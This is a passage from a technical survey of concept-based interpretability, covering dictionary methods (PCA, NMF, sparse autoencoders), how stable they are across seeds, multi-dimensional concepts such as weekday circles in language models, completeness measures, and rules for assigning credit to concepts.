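|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
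| Share of amounts equal to zero | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in the directions between subsets of the data | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between original and rebuilt distributions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance of rebuilt activations from real ones | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

PCA provably has the lowest reconstruction error possible for a given number of directions. But it uses every direction for every image, and its directions changed a lot when the data changed. K-means was the most stable, but it had the highest error because it replaces each vector with a cluster centre. NMF came close to PCA's reconstruction error while setting 44% of the amounts to zero, and its directions were nearly as stable as those of k-means. The other two networks gave the same rankings for reconstruction error and for stability.

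Fel and colleagues therefore prefer NMF as a compromise. This makes sense for explanations that people have to read, although NMF isn't the outright best method in any of the five rows. The measures also improved towards the last layer of ResNet50, which supports the usual practice of factoring a late layer. However, like SpLiCE's amounts, the measures don't show whether the classifier uses a concept.

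### Sparse autoencoders

A few dozen directions may be enough for one class of images, but a language model deals with far more subjects. The usual algorithms for NMF and k-means are also awkward to run on billions of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder learns from small batches, like any other neural network. For an activation vector $a$, it computes

$$u = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, u + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

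The first step, the encoder, calculates the amount of each concept. The function $\sigma$ removes negative values and, in some versions, small ones. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which are the concept directions. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j u_j,$$

in which the second term is a penalty that keeps most amounts at zero, as in SpLiCE. The TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest amounts for each input. For example, it might use at most 64 of 16,384 directions for each token, meaning a word or a piece of one. JumpReLU, a third version, learns a separate threshold for every direction.

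In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with two variants of NMF on four large vision models. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations more accurately with the same number of active concepts, but they were much less reproducible. When Fel and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder several times on the same activations from the vision model DINOv2, changing only the random seed for the starting weights, the best one-to-one matching between the dictionaries from two runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. They interpreted this, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts survived and half were new. The average would also be 0.5 if every direction had shifted by 60 degrees, so telling these cases apart requires looking at the individual directions.

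### Different seeds, different concepts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 directions, on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired each direction in one autoencoder with a direction in the other so that the total similarity was as large as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a direction as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the directions were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 directions, 30% were.

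Adding more runs helped slowly, and after nine, about 35% of a dictionary's directions still appeared in no other dictionary. Some of these directions had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary can therefore miss concepts that people would understand, and an explanation based on it cannot include them.

Earlier results were more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its results were robust across two random seeds, and some early work found that autoencoders shared over 90% of their directions. Paulo and Belrose point out that those autoencoders were smaller and penalised large amounts instead of using TopK. In their own tests, autoencoders trained with the penalty also agreed more, while larger dictionaries agreed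 less. They conclude that a sparse autoencoder finds one useful way to divide up the activations, and that we shouldn't treat its dictionary as the list of concepts the model uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the disagreement is concentrated in certain directions. The researchers trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each direction reappeared in the other runs, again requiring a cosine of at least 0.7 for a match. About 52% of the directions reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The average chance of reappearing was 75%, far above the 42% in Pythia. The two numbers don't conflict, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

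The unstable directions also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable directions for every stable one. Switching off the stable directions still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. The instability is therefore less worrying for the model's behaviour in general, although a rare direction could still decide a particular prediction.

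Choosing a type of autoencoder involves a trade-off between the stability of the directions and how much of the variance in the activations they explain. With about 60 active directions per token, the penalised version had almost no unstable directions (0.3%) but explained only 83.3% of the variance. TopK explained 89.2% but had 9.8% unstable directions. JumpReLU was in between, with 88.4% explained and 3.4% unstable. Training TopK for longer, even to 10 billion tokens, reduced its unstable share only to about 8%.

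This instability may arise partly because several concepts share a small region of activation space, where many sets of axes fit equally well. The individual unstable directions in GPT-2 rarely reappeared, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They created 100 known directions in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a direction found in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The experiment shows that crowding is enough to cause instability, though instability in real models may also have other causes.

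### Splitting and absorption

The size of an autoencoder's dictionary also affects which concepts it finds. A small autoencoder may have one direction for words that start with L, while a larger one may divide those words among two or more directions, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detected it in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, by training classifiers that could use only a fixed number of directions. For L, a classifier with two directions was much more accurate than one with a single direction, which suggests that the concept had split. For N, the second direction improved accuracy only slightly.

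Absorption is harder to notice. An autoencoder might have a general direction for "starts with L" and a specific one for the word "lion". The specific direction can also encode the first letter, so that the general one fails to activate on "lion" but still activates on most other L-words. Wider and sparser autoencoders had higher rates of absorption.

The bus crops show why sparsity encourages this. When the "wheel" and "window" directions are rescaled to length 1, their amounts in crop 3 are 2.83 and 4.24, which add up to 7.07. A third direction that points along crop 3's own activations, $(2,3,5)$, also rebuilds the crop perfectly, but with a single amount of 6.16, which lowers both the penalty and the number of active concepts. The amount of "wheel" is then zero even though the crop shows a wheel, so an explanation of the network's prediction would give "wheel" no credit.

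### More stable dictionaries

An archetypal sparse autoencoder, the remedy that Fel and colleagues propose, limits where the directions can lie. An ordinary decoder can place a direction anywhere in activation space. In the archetypal version, each direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the rows of $A$ are the activations, the dictionary is

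$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1.$$

This keeps every direction inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data. Fel and colleagues report that the dictionaries are about as stable as those from the classical methods. A relaxed version allows small steps outside the hull and reconstructs activations as well as standard autoencoders do.

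The constraint is a problem when concepts always occur together. If the data contained only bus crops 3 and 4, every weighted average would include some window, and the strict version could never isolate "wheel". Checking that results are stable across runs would not reveal this, because each run could return the same mixture.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several independently trained autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much of the variance as a standard autoencoder and had far fewer unstable directions. But this training also made some directions less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. The method also requires training several autoencoders to obtain one.

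### Learning directions in pairs

All these methods score a dictionary by how well it reconstructs the activations, including any noise in them. Doumanoglou and colleagues find concepts without reconstructing the activations, by learning two directions for each concept, one for detecting it and one for encoding it.

The bus crops already contain such a pair. The network encodes "wheel" along $s = (1, 0, 1)$, but the formula for its amount, $(2a_1 - a_2 + a_3)/3$, measures it along $w = (2, -1, 1)/3$. Because $w \cdot s = 1$ and the dot product of $w$ with the "window" direction is zero, adding a unit of wheel raises the measured amount by exactly 1, and adding a unit of window does not change it.

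The method learns the detecting directions first in its chain of calculations. For a patch of an image with activations $a$, detector $i$ outputs a number between 0 and 1:

$$y_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot a - b_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the S-shaped logistic function and $b_i$ is a threshold. No labels say what the detectors should respond to. Instead, training rewards detectors that give clear answers and leave a wide margin between patches with and without the concept. It also rewards solutions in which each patch activates only a few detectors, and penalises detectors that respond to almost nothing or almost everything.

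The encoding directions then follow from the correction that Haufe and colleagues introduced for brain imaging. If $z_i = w_i \cdot a$ is the detector's reading, the estimate is

$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, z_i)}{\operatorname{var}(z_i)}.$$

Correlated concepts distort the estimate, as with stripes and brightness. A patch that shows a car rarely shows a tree, so the direction estimated for "car" from all patches would point partly away from "tree". Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore use only the patches where the detector finds the concept. They also train each detector to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of the other concepts.

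The last part of the method links the concepts to the network's predictions. It shifts an image's activations to the point where every detector is exactly at the threshold between concept present and concept absent. It then rewards directions for which the network's prediction at that point is as uncertain as possible. In three of four comparisons, this did better than an earlier way of using the network's predictions, by up to 22.56% on measures of interpretability. This approach assumes that the network has no preferred class when no concept is clearly present. A network that defaults to one class when an image contains nothing familiar would violate that assumption.

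On artificial data with three concepts and two sources of noise in eight dimensions, each detector matched one true concept perfectly. The data followed the equations that the method assumes, so the result shows that the training procedure works when those assumptions hold. For real vision networks, Doumanoglou and colleagues report that the method's concepts often scored substantially better on interpretability than those from other unsupervised methods.

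### Naming the directions

A discovered direction has no name. The simplest way to name it is to look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and decide what they have in common. Network Dissection automates this for images by comparing the regions where a detector is active with regions that people have labelled, and choosing the label whose regions overlap most. For text, a language model typically reads passages that activate the direction and writes a description. A second step scores the description by how well it separates new passages that activate the direction from passages that don't. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, which used 100 passages of each kind, the average score was 0.72 out of 1.

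A direction can be misnamed when it responds to more than one thing. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, factored a layer of the image classifier Inception V3 into perpendicular directions and kept the ones that most affected each class. The main direction for "police van" responded to parts of vehicles and also to dogs' paws. Someone who looked only at a few vans would have called it "vehicle part". Graziani and colleagues clustered the images with the largest values along this direction and replaced it with one vector per cluster, including one for police logo graphics and another for dog fur.

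An automatic label can also be too narrow or too broad. Network Dissection can only assign labels from its dataset, so a direction for an unlisted property gets the nearest listed name, or none. With absorption, "starts with L" correctly describes a direction for most words but not for "lion". A test on randomly chosen passages may include the word "lion" too rarely for this error to lower the label's score.

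Even a high score doesn't show that the network learned the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, and the automatic descriptions could still score highly. Random weights still pass on information about the input, so a direction can respond to a particular word and be described accurately. Comparing seeds did distinguish the trained GPT-2 from the random one. Over a wide range of similarity thresholds, the trained model kept a large set of stable directions, while most directions in the random model did not reappear.

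## Can one concept need more than one direction?

The unstable directions that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 together spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. A subspace contains every vector that can be built by combining a set of directions, so one direction gives a line and two give a plane. One response is to treat the whole subspace as the concept and stop looking for the right axes inside it.

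*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a subspace of any dimension, at any angle to the others. This definition includes the earlier ones as special cases: a single neuron, one of a set of perpendicular directions (as in PCA), or a direction at any angle to the others.

### From activations to subspaces

MCD collects the activation vectors from individual positions in many images and groups them by sparse subspace clustering. A vector in a plane can be written as a weighted sum of two other vectors from that plane, but building it from vectors outside the plane usually takes more. The algorithm therefore expresses each activation vector as a weighted sum of as few of the others as possible. Vectors that appear in each other's sums get strong links, and a second algorithm divides the network into clusters. K-means instead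 groups vectors that lie close together, so it may separate the vectors for a faint wheel and a strong one even if both lie on the same line through zero.

PCA then finds the main directions within each cluster, and a statistical estimate of the cluster's dimension determines how many to keep. These directions span the concept's subspace. Everything perpendicular to all the concepts forms one more subspace, the orthogonal complement, which contains the residual. An activation vector $a$ then splits into one part per subspace:

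$$a = a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n + a_\perp.$$

If the rest of the network is linear, with the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ for a class, the contributions follow directly:

$$\text{logit} - b = w \cdot a_1 + \dots + w \cdot a_n + w \cdot a_\perp.$$

Suppose a network represents wheels seen from the side along the first of four coordinates and wheels seen at an angle along the second. "Wheel" is then a plane, and "window" might be the line along $(0,1,1,0)$. For the activations $a = (2,3,1,1)$, only "window" can supply the third coordinate, so the window part is $(0,1,1,0)$. This leaves $(2,2,0,0)$ for "wheel" and $(0,0,0,1)$ for the complement. With class weights $w = (1,2,1,1)$, "wheel" contributes 6, "window" 3 and the complement 1, for a total of $w \cdot a = 10$.

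These numbers are meaningful only if the split is unique. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two subspaces share a vector other than zero. This held in all their experiments, but it doesn't guarantee a unique split. For example, three different lines in one plane can meet only at zero, yet there are many ways to divide a vector in that plane among them. The split is unique only if no concept's subspace contains a non-zero vector that is a sum of vectors from the other concepts' subspaces.

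A subspace also separates how strongly a concept is present from how much it contributes to the logit, which a single direction ties together. The length of the wheel part, here 2.83, measures how strongly the concept is present. A wheel part of $(2.83, 0, 0, 0)$ has the same length but contributes only 2.83 to the logit instead of 6, because this class gives more weight to wheels seen at an angle. MCD therefore draws two heatmaps for each concept, one for its strength and one for its contribution. Even when Vielhaben and colleagues counted only positive contributions, the average correlation between the two maps was 0.45. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in its definition of a concept extractor. One function computes the concept's representation, which may be a vector, and another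 turns it into a number between 0 and 1 for how far the concept is present.

For one class with a linear head, however, a single vector is enough to calculate the contribution of the whole plane. In the example, the wheel contribution always equals $(1, 2, -2, 0) \cdot a$. A class with different weights would use the same wheel plane but need a different vector. The plane therefore helps describe what several predictions have in common, and it determines the right vector for each class.

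### How much of a class the concepts cover

To decide how many concepts a class needs, Vielhaben and colleagues measure how much of its weight vector lies within the space that the concepts span. If $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ in the orthogonal complement, their weight-based completeness score is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\|w_\perp\|^2}{\|w\|^2}.$$

In the example, $\|w\|^2 = 7$ and $\|w_\perp\|^2 = 1$, so the score is about 0.86. The score is the same for every photograph, as is the length of the residual vector in Interpretable Basis Decomposition.

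They compared four ways of finding concepts in the last hidden layer of ResNet50v2, a ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure. For each of ten ImageNet classes, including police van, zebra and golden retriever, they added concepts until the score reached 0.5. The table shows averages over the classes. The total dimensions are approximate because they are the product of the averages in the two columns before them.

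| Method | Dimensions per concept | Concepts needed | Total dimensions | Typical angle between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 44.2 | 4.8 | 212 | 68° |
| The same, made perpendicular | 44.2 | 4.8 | 212 | 90° |
| k-means clusters with a PCA basis | 74.7 | 2.7 | 202 | 48° |
| PCA alone | 1 | 146.7 | 147 | 90° |

MCD needs about 30 times fewer concepts than PCA, which Vielhaben and colleagues count as a major advantage, since an explanation with 147 entries is hard to read. MCD's list is shorter because each concept combines about 44 directions, but in total it uses more dimensions than PCA, about 212 instead of 147. One could also sort the 147 PCA directions into five groups and report each group as a concept, so the case for MCD depends on whether its groups are meaningful.

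The score cannot show whether a concept needs more than one direction, because a large enough subspace contains any weight vector. A single concept spanning all 2,048 dimensions of ResNet50v2's activations would score 1. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge this trivial solution and therefore also report the number of dimensions. A random subspace of 212 dimensions would score about 0.10 on average (212 divided by 2,048), so a score of 0.5 is well above chance. Using the class's own weight vector as the only concept would also score 1, with just one dimension. But that explanation would be circular, because the concept would be the same direction the network already uses to recognise police vans.

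The number of concepts also depends heavily on how the network was trained. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", the score was 0.89 for the original ResNet50 and 0.84 for the vision transformer Swin-T, but only 0.49 for ResNet50v2, which has the same architecture as ResNet50. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less of the weights in ResNet50v2 than three did in ResNet50. Vielhaben and colleagues take this as a sign that the newer training produces a richer set of features.

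### Why perpendicular concepts can hide each other

PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular, but ordinary training doesn't impose this constraint on a network's concepts. To test whether the constraint matters, Vielhaben and colleagues removed concepts from images, starting with the one that contributed most, and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. To remove a concept, they assigned each position in the image to the concept that was strongest there, erased the positions assigned to the concept being removed, and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels.

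With the two perpendicular methods, removing the first concept lowered the model's accuracy, but removing more did not lower it further, so only one concept seemed to matter. In a photograph of a golden retriever, these methods assigned the head and the fur to the same concept, while MCD separated them. A concept that covers the entire dog produces the fastest drop in accuracy, so a fast drop alone is not a good result. Among the methods where accuracy kept dropping as more concepts were removed, it dropped fastest with MCD, ahead of k-means and ACE.

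A two-dimensional example shows how perpendicular concepts can produce this result. Suppose a network represents "head" along $(1, 0)$ and "fur" along $(0.8, 0.6)$. The directions overlap because both concepts are typical of dogs. The class weights are $(4, 1)$, and a patch of fur has the activations $(4, 3)$, which is 5 units of "fur" and no "head". The patch contributes $16 + 3 = 19$ to the logit, all of it from "fur".

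The perpendicular version of MCD starts with the concept that covers most of the class weights, in this case "head". It then rotates "fur" to $(0, 1)$ to make it perpendicular. The same patch now contains 4 units of "head" and 3 of "fur", so "head" gets 16 of the 19 points. Because "head" is also the stronger concept, the removal test assigns the patch to it. Removing "head" then erases both the head and the fur, so removing "fur" afterwards changes little. PCA can have the same problem, as in the bus crops, where its first direction responded to both wheels and windows.

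This test is stronger evidence for letting concepts overlap than for giving them many dimensions. The perpendicular version of MCD also used 44-dimensional concepts, yet it failed in much the same way as PCA. Vielhaben and colleagues did not test a method that used single directions at arbitrary angles and calculated each concept's contribution for each image. ACE comes closest, but it only has TCAV scores for the whole class, so they had to remove its concepts in the same order for every image.

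### The difficulty of naming a subspace

A subspace is harder to name from its top images than a single direction is, because in 44 dimensions two images can both activate the concept strongly while pointing in quite different directions.

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by examples, matched the region. They were right 31.2% of the time with MCD and 42.9% with ACE, compared with 20% for guessing. They said they recognised 50.3% of MCD's concepts, but only 38.4% when the researchers excluded concepts that a participant had described in the same words as another. MCD's concepts were therefore often recognisable individually but hard to tell apart. The study required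 at least five concepts per class, slightly more than MCD had needed on average to reach a score of 0.5 on ResNet50v2, and this may have made the concepts more alike.

Grobrügge and colleagues then changed how the method finds concepts but kept the subspaces. Their version, HU-MCD, cuts each image into segments with the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects and their parts. It computes activations for one segment at a time, masking the rest of the image inside the network so that no artificial background affects them. The same participants matched 70.2% of the regions correctly with this version, and its accuracy in removal tests was similar to MCD's or better. A concept can therefore have many dimensions and still be easy to recognise if the clusters contain coherent parts of images.

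Starting from segments also limits what HU-MCD can find. *ConceptScope* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders for the same purpose, criticises HU-MCD for missing textures, colours and subtypes of objects. For example, HU-MCD typically finds "airplane" or "sky", while the autoencoders find separate concepts for military aircraft, commercial airplanes and jets. *ConceptScope* presents a competing method, but its criticism is plausible because a segment of a whole aircraft includes its shape, colour and type together.

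### Weekdays in a circle

The image experiments show that subspaces can be convenient, but not that any particular concept needs one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need more than one direction. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds an example of the second. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

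A circle is irreducible in this sense. If day $d$ of the week has the coordinates $(\cos(2\pi d/7), \sin(2\pi d/7))$, with Monday as $d = 0$, then Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62. They differ only in the second coordinate, which is 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday, so the two coordinates are neither independent nor active at different times.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. The three groups in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. However, the researchers found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret,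 and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activations for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the logits towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer. They concluded that the circles are the basic unit of computation for these tasks. However, having a circle does not mean a model can calculate with it. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

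Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they took the part of the activations that held the sum in "6+8=" and copied it into a question about months, the model answered "February". Copying from a month question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, and switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

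This result is compatible with the earlier intervention, which changed the day or month that the model started from, because the circle can supply that input even if the model doesn't calculate by moving around it. Feucht and colleagues also found that the model represents the sum on several other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Each of these also takes up a plane, so the result doesn't show that single directions are enough. They studied only one model and only questions that require addition.

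Researchers also disagree about whether the circle of weekdays represents continuous time. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" moved Tuesday's activations slightly towards Monday, which suggested that it might. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day on the circle changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a movement of the same size outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours.

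Gupta and colleagues also tried prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations mostly stayed on the line from the centre to one of the two days, and moved closer to the centre as the uncertainty increased. They therefore describe the weekdays as seven spokes. They note that weekdays are a discrete concept, so a continuous one such as colour might behave differently.

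If this is right, one could also describe the weekdays as seven directions in a shared plane, with distance from the centre as the strength of each. This would resemble the pentagon in which Elhage and colleagues' small network stored five features. This description would not explain why the days fall in calendar order, but Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that correlations in the training data can produce such circular arrangements. The choice between one two-dimensional concept and seven overlapping one-dimensional concepts may then depend on whether an explanation concerns the week as a whole or a single day, such as Tuesday.

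*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a sparse autoencoder can capture a curved structure, such as a circle representing the days of the week. A small group of directions can together span the whole circle, or many directions can each respond to one section of it. In the second case, an explanation that lists directions separately splits the week's contribution among many entries, each of which may look minor. Reporting the contribution of the week as a whole requires first identifying which directions belong together, for example by clustering them as Engels and colleagues did.

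## How is credit for a prediction divided among the concepts?

Once a dictionary is fixed, whether its entries are single directions or subspaces, the explanation still needs a number for each concept's contribution to the prediction. Two kinds of completeness matter. Model completeness is the degree to which the model's outputs can be recovered from the concept values. Attribution completeness means that the concept contributions plus a baseline add up to the model's score.

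Neither property implies the other. If a score is the product of two concept amounts, the amounts determine it exactly, but some common rules produce contributions that don't add up to it. Dividing a zebra logit of 12 equally among any five concepts gives each 2.4 points, and these contributions add up to 12 even if the five directions have nothing to do with zebras.

### Measuring what the concepts retain

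In *On Completeness-aware Concept-based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced a completeness score for a set of concept directions. For each part of an input, such as a region of an image or ten consecutive words of a text, they take the dot product of the activations with every concept direction. They set values below a threshold to zero because a low value means only that the concept is absent. They then rescale each part's vector of values to length 1. The vectors for all parts together form the concept scores $s(x)$.

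A small network $\psi$ with 500 hidden units then translates the concept scores back into activations, and the model's own prediction head $g$ turns these into a prediction. If $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{\max_{\psi}\, \text{accuracy}\big(g(\psi(s(x)))\big) - a_r}{\text{accuracy}\big(f(x)\big) - a_r}.$$

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%. If predictions from the concept scores are right 80% of the time, the completeness is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$.

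Because this score is based on accuracy, it can equal 1 even when the concepts lead to different answers from the model's. Kůr and colleagues instead define a model completeness error, which is the smallest root-mean-square difference between the model's outputs and any function of the concept values. Both measures need data, unlike the weight-based score of Vielhaben and colleagues.

### From reconstruction to completeness

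Most discovery methods minimise the reconstruction error of the activations, which says nothing directly about predictions. Kůr and colleagues connect the two. They treat a discovery method as an encoder followed by a decoder, as in a sparse autoencoder. Passing the rebuilt activations through the model's head gives a rebuilt output, and the difference between original and rebuilt outputs is the fidelity error. They measure both errors as root-mean-square averages over the inputs. The result is a chain of two inequalities:

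$$\text{model completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L_g \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

The first holds because the decoder followed by the model's head is a function of the concept values, so the best possible function of those values does at least as well.

The second depends on how much the head can magnify a difference between two activation vectors. If the vectors are a distance $d$ apart, their outputs are at most $L_g d$ apart, where $L_g$ is the head's Lipschitz constant. For a single logit with a linear head, $L_g$ is the length of the class weight vector.

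This limit can be much larger than the actual error, as it is for the bus photograph with activations $(1, 2, 0.5)$. The closest non-negative fit, 2.2 units of "window", rebuilds the activations as $(1.32, 1.76, 0)$, which is 0.64 away from the original. The class weights $(2, 1, 1)$ have length 2.45, so the logit could be wrong by as much as $2.45 \times 0.64 = 1.57$. It is wrong by only 0.1 because the difference between the two activation vectors is almost perpendicular to the class weights.

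Kůr and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-50. For each of three random seeds, they fitted the concepts on half of 25,000 ImageNet images and measured the errors on the other half. They tried PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, each with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was 25% to 27% of its upper limit in every case. One stage earlier, where the activations still form a grid, it was 9% to 11%, partly because errors at different positions cancel when the network averages over the grid.

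They also trained new heads on the concept values to test whether the values contained information that the decoder and original head did not use. The new heads reduced the error by at most about 9%. For these dictionaries, most of the fidelity error seems to come from information missing from the concept values, although a better head might recover more.

The guarantee is most useful near the output, where the head is simple. For deeper heads, one can multiply the limits for the individual layers, but the product may be too large to be informative. Yeh and colleagues similarly point out that although PCA minimises reconstruction error, small errors in the middle of a network can grow in later layers, so the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error need not give the most accurate predictions.

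### Five rules for a concept's contribution

With the dictionary fixed, a prediction's score becomes a function of the concept amounts, $u = (u_1, \dots, u_k)$. Write $\gamma(u)$ for the decoded head, which rebuilds the activations from these amounts and computes the score. Its value with no concepts, $\gamma(0)$, is the baseline. There are several reasonable ways to define what concept $i$ contributes:

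- Insertion adds the concept to the baseline by itself: $\gamma(0, \dots, u_i, \dots, 0) - \gamma(0)$.
- Occlusion removes the concept and leaves the others in place: $\gamma(u) - \gamma(u \text{ with } u_i = 0)$.
- Gradient times input multiplies the concept's amount by the slope of the score: $u_i \, \partial \gamma / \partial u_i$.
- The Shapley value adds the concepts one at a time, records how much the score changes when concept $i$ joins, and averages this over every possible order.
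- The Sobol index multiplies every amount by a random factor between 0 and 1 and calculates how much of the resulting variation in the score involves concept $i$.

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient along a concept's direction by the amount of that concept in the input, an amount the TCAV score leaves out. Stripes therefore contribute nothing to the prediction for a photograph without stripes, even if the gradient is large.

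The Sobol index, which CRAFT uses, needs a more exact definition. If $m$ is the list of random factors, $u \odot m$ the list of scaled amounts, and $m_{\sim i}$ all the factors except the one for concept $i$, the index is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}\big(\gamma(u \odot m) \mid m_{\sim i}\big)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}\big(\gamma(u \odot m)\big)}.$$

A concept's share is the variation that remains, on average, when every factor except the concept's own stays fixed, divided by the total variation.

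### Why the rules agree for an affine head

An affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant. If the decoder is linear and the head is the network's last layer, the decoded head is affine:

$$\gamma(u) = b + a_1 u_1 + \dots + a_k u_k.$$

Insertion adds only concept $i$'s term to the constant $b$, so the concept's contribution is $a_i u_i$. Occlusion removes that term from the full sum, so it also gives $a_i u_i$. Gradient times input gives the same result because the slope is $a_i$ everywhere. The Shapley value does too, because a concept adds the same amount regardless of the order in which concepts are added. The contributions and $b$ therefore add up exactly to the rebuilt score.

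Crop 4 of the bus photographs contains 4 units of "wheel", $(1, 0, 1)$, and 3 units of "window", $(0, 1, 1)$. With the class weights $(2, 1, 1)$, each unit of "wheel" adds 3 to the logit and each unit of "window" adds 2. Under all four rules, "wheel" contributes 12 points and "window" 6, for a total of 18.

The Sobol indices are different even in this case. The variation due to a concept depends on the square of its contribution, so "wheel" gets $144/(144 + 36) = 0.8$ and "window" gets 0.2, although they contribute two thirds and one third of the logit. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the score by 12 gets the same index as one that raises it by 12. The index is therefore useful for ranking concepts by how much they matter, but not for dividing a score among them.

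A contribution for every image also makes it possible to compare predictions within a class. Fel and colleagues did this in their 2023 comparison of the classical methods. They used integrated gradients, which multiplies each amount by the average slope along a straight line from zero to $u$. With an affine head, this also equals $a_i u_i$. (Their appendix derives half this value, but the extra factor of one half is a slip and does not affect the ranking.)

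For the class "lemon", peel texture contributed most to the prediction in 90% of the images. In a small group of images, a concept that looked like a pile of round, yellow objects contributed most, and the network classified only 40% of these images correctly. Peel texture also contributed most in an image of an orange that the network mistook for a lemon. A single ranking of concepts for the whole class would hide these differences between images.

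### When concepts interact

The rules disagree when the effect of one concept depends on another. Suppose the head's output is $v_1 v_2$, the product of two concept amounts, and both amounts are 1. The score is 1 and the baseline is 0. Removing either concept lowers the score to 0, so occlusion gives each concept 1 point, for a total of 2. The slope for each concept equals the amount of the other, so gradient times input also gives each concept 1 point. Adding either concept alone leaves the score at 0, so insertion gives each concept 0 points.

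The Shapley values average each concept's contribution over the two orders in which the concepts can join. In either order, the first concept adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each concept comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets one half, and the total is 1.

To illustrate the differences, the table shows the credit each of two concepts receives for three heads that all output 1 at $(1, 1)$ and 0 at $(0, 0)$. In the first head, each concept independently adds 0.5. The second outputs 1 only when both concepts are present, and the third outputs 1 when either is present.

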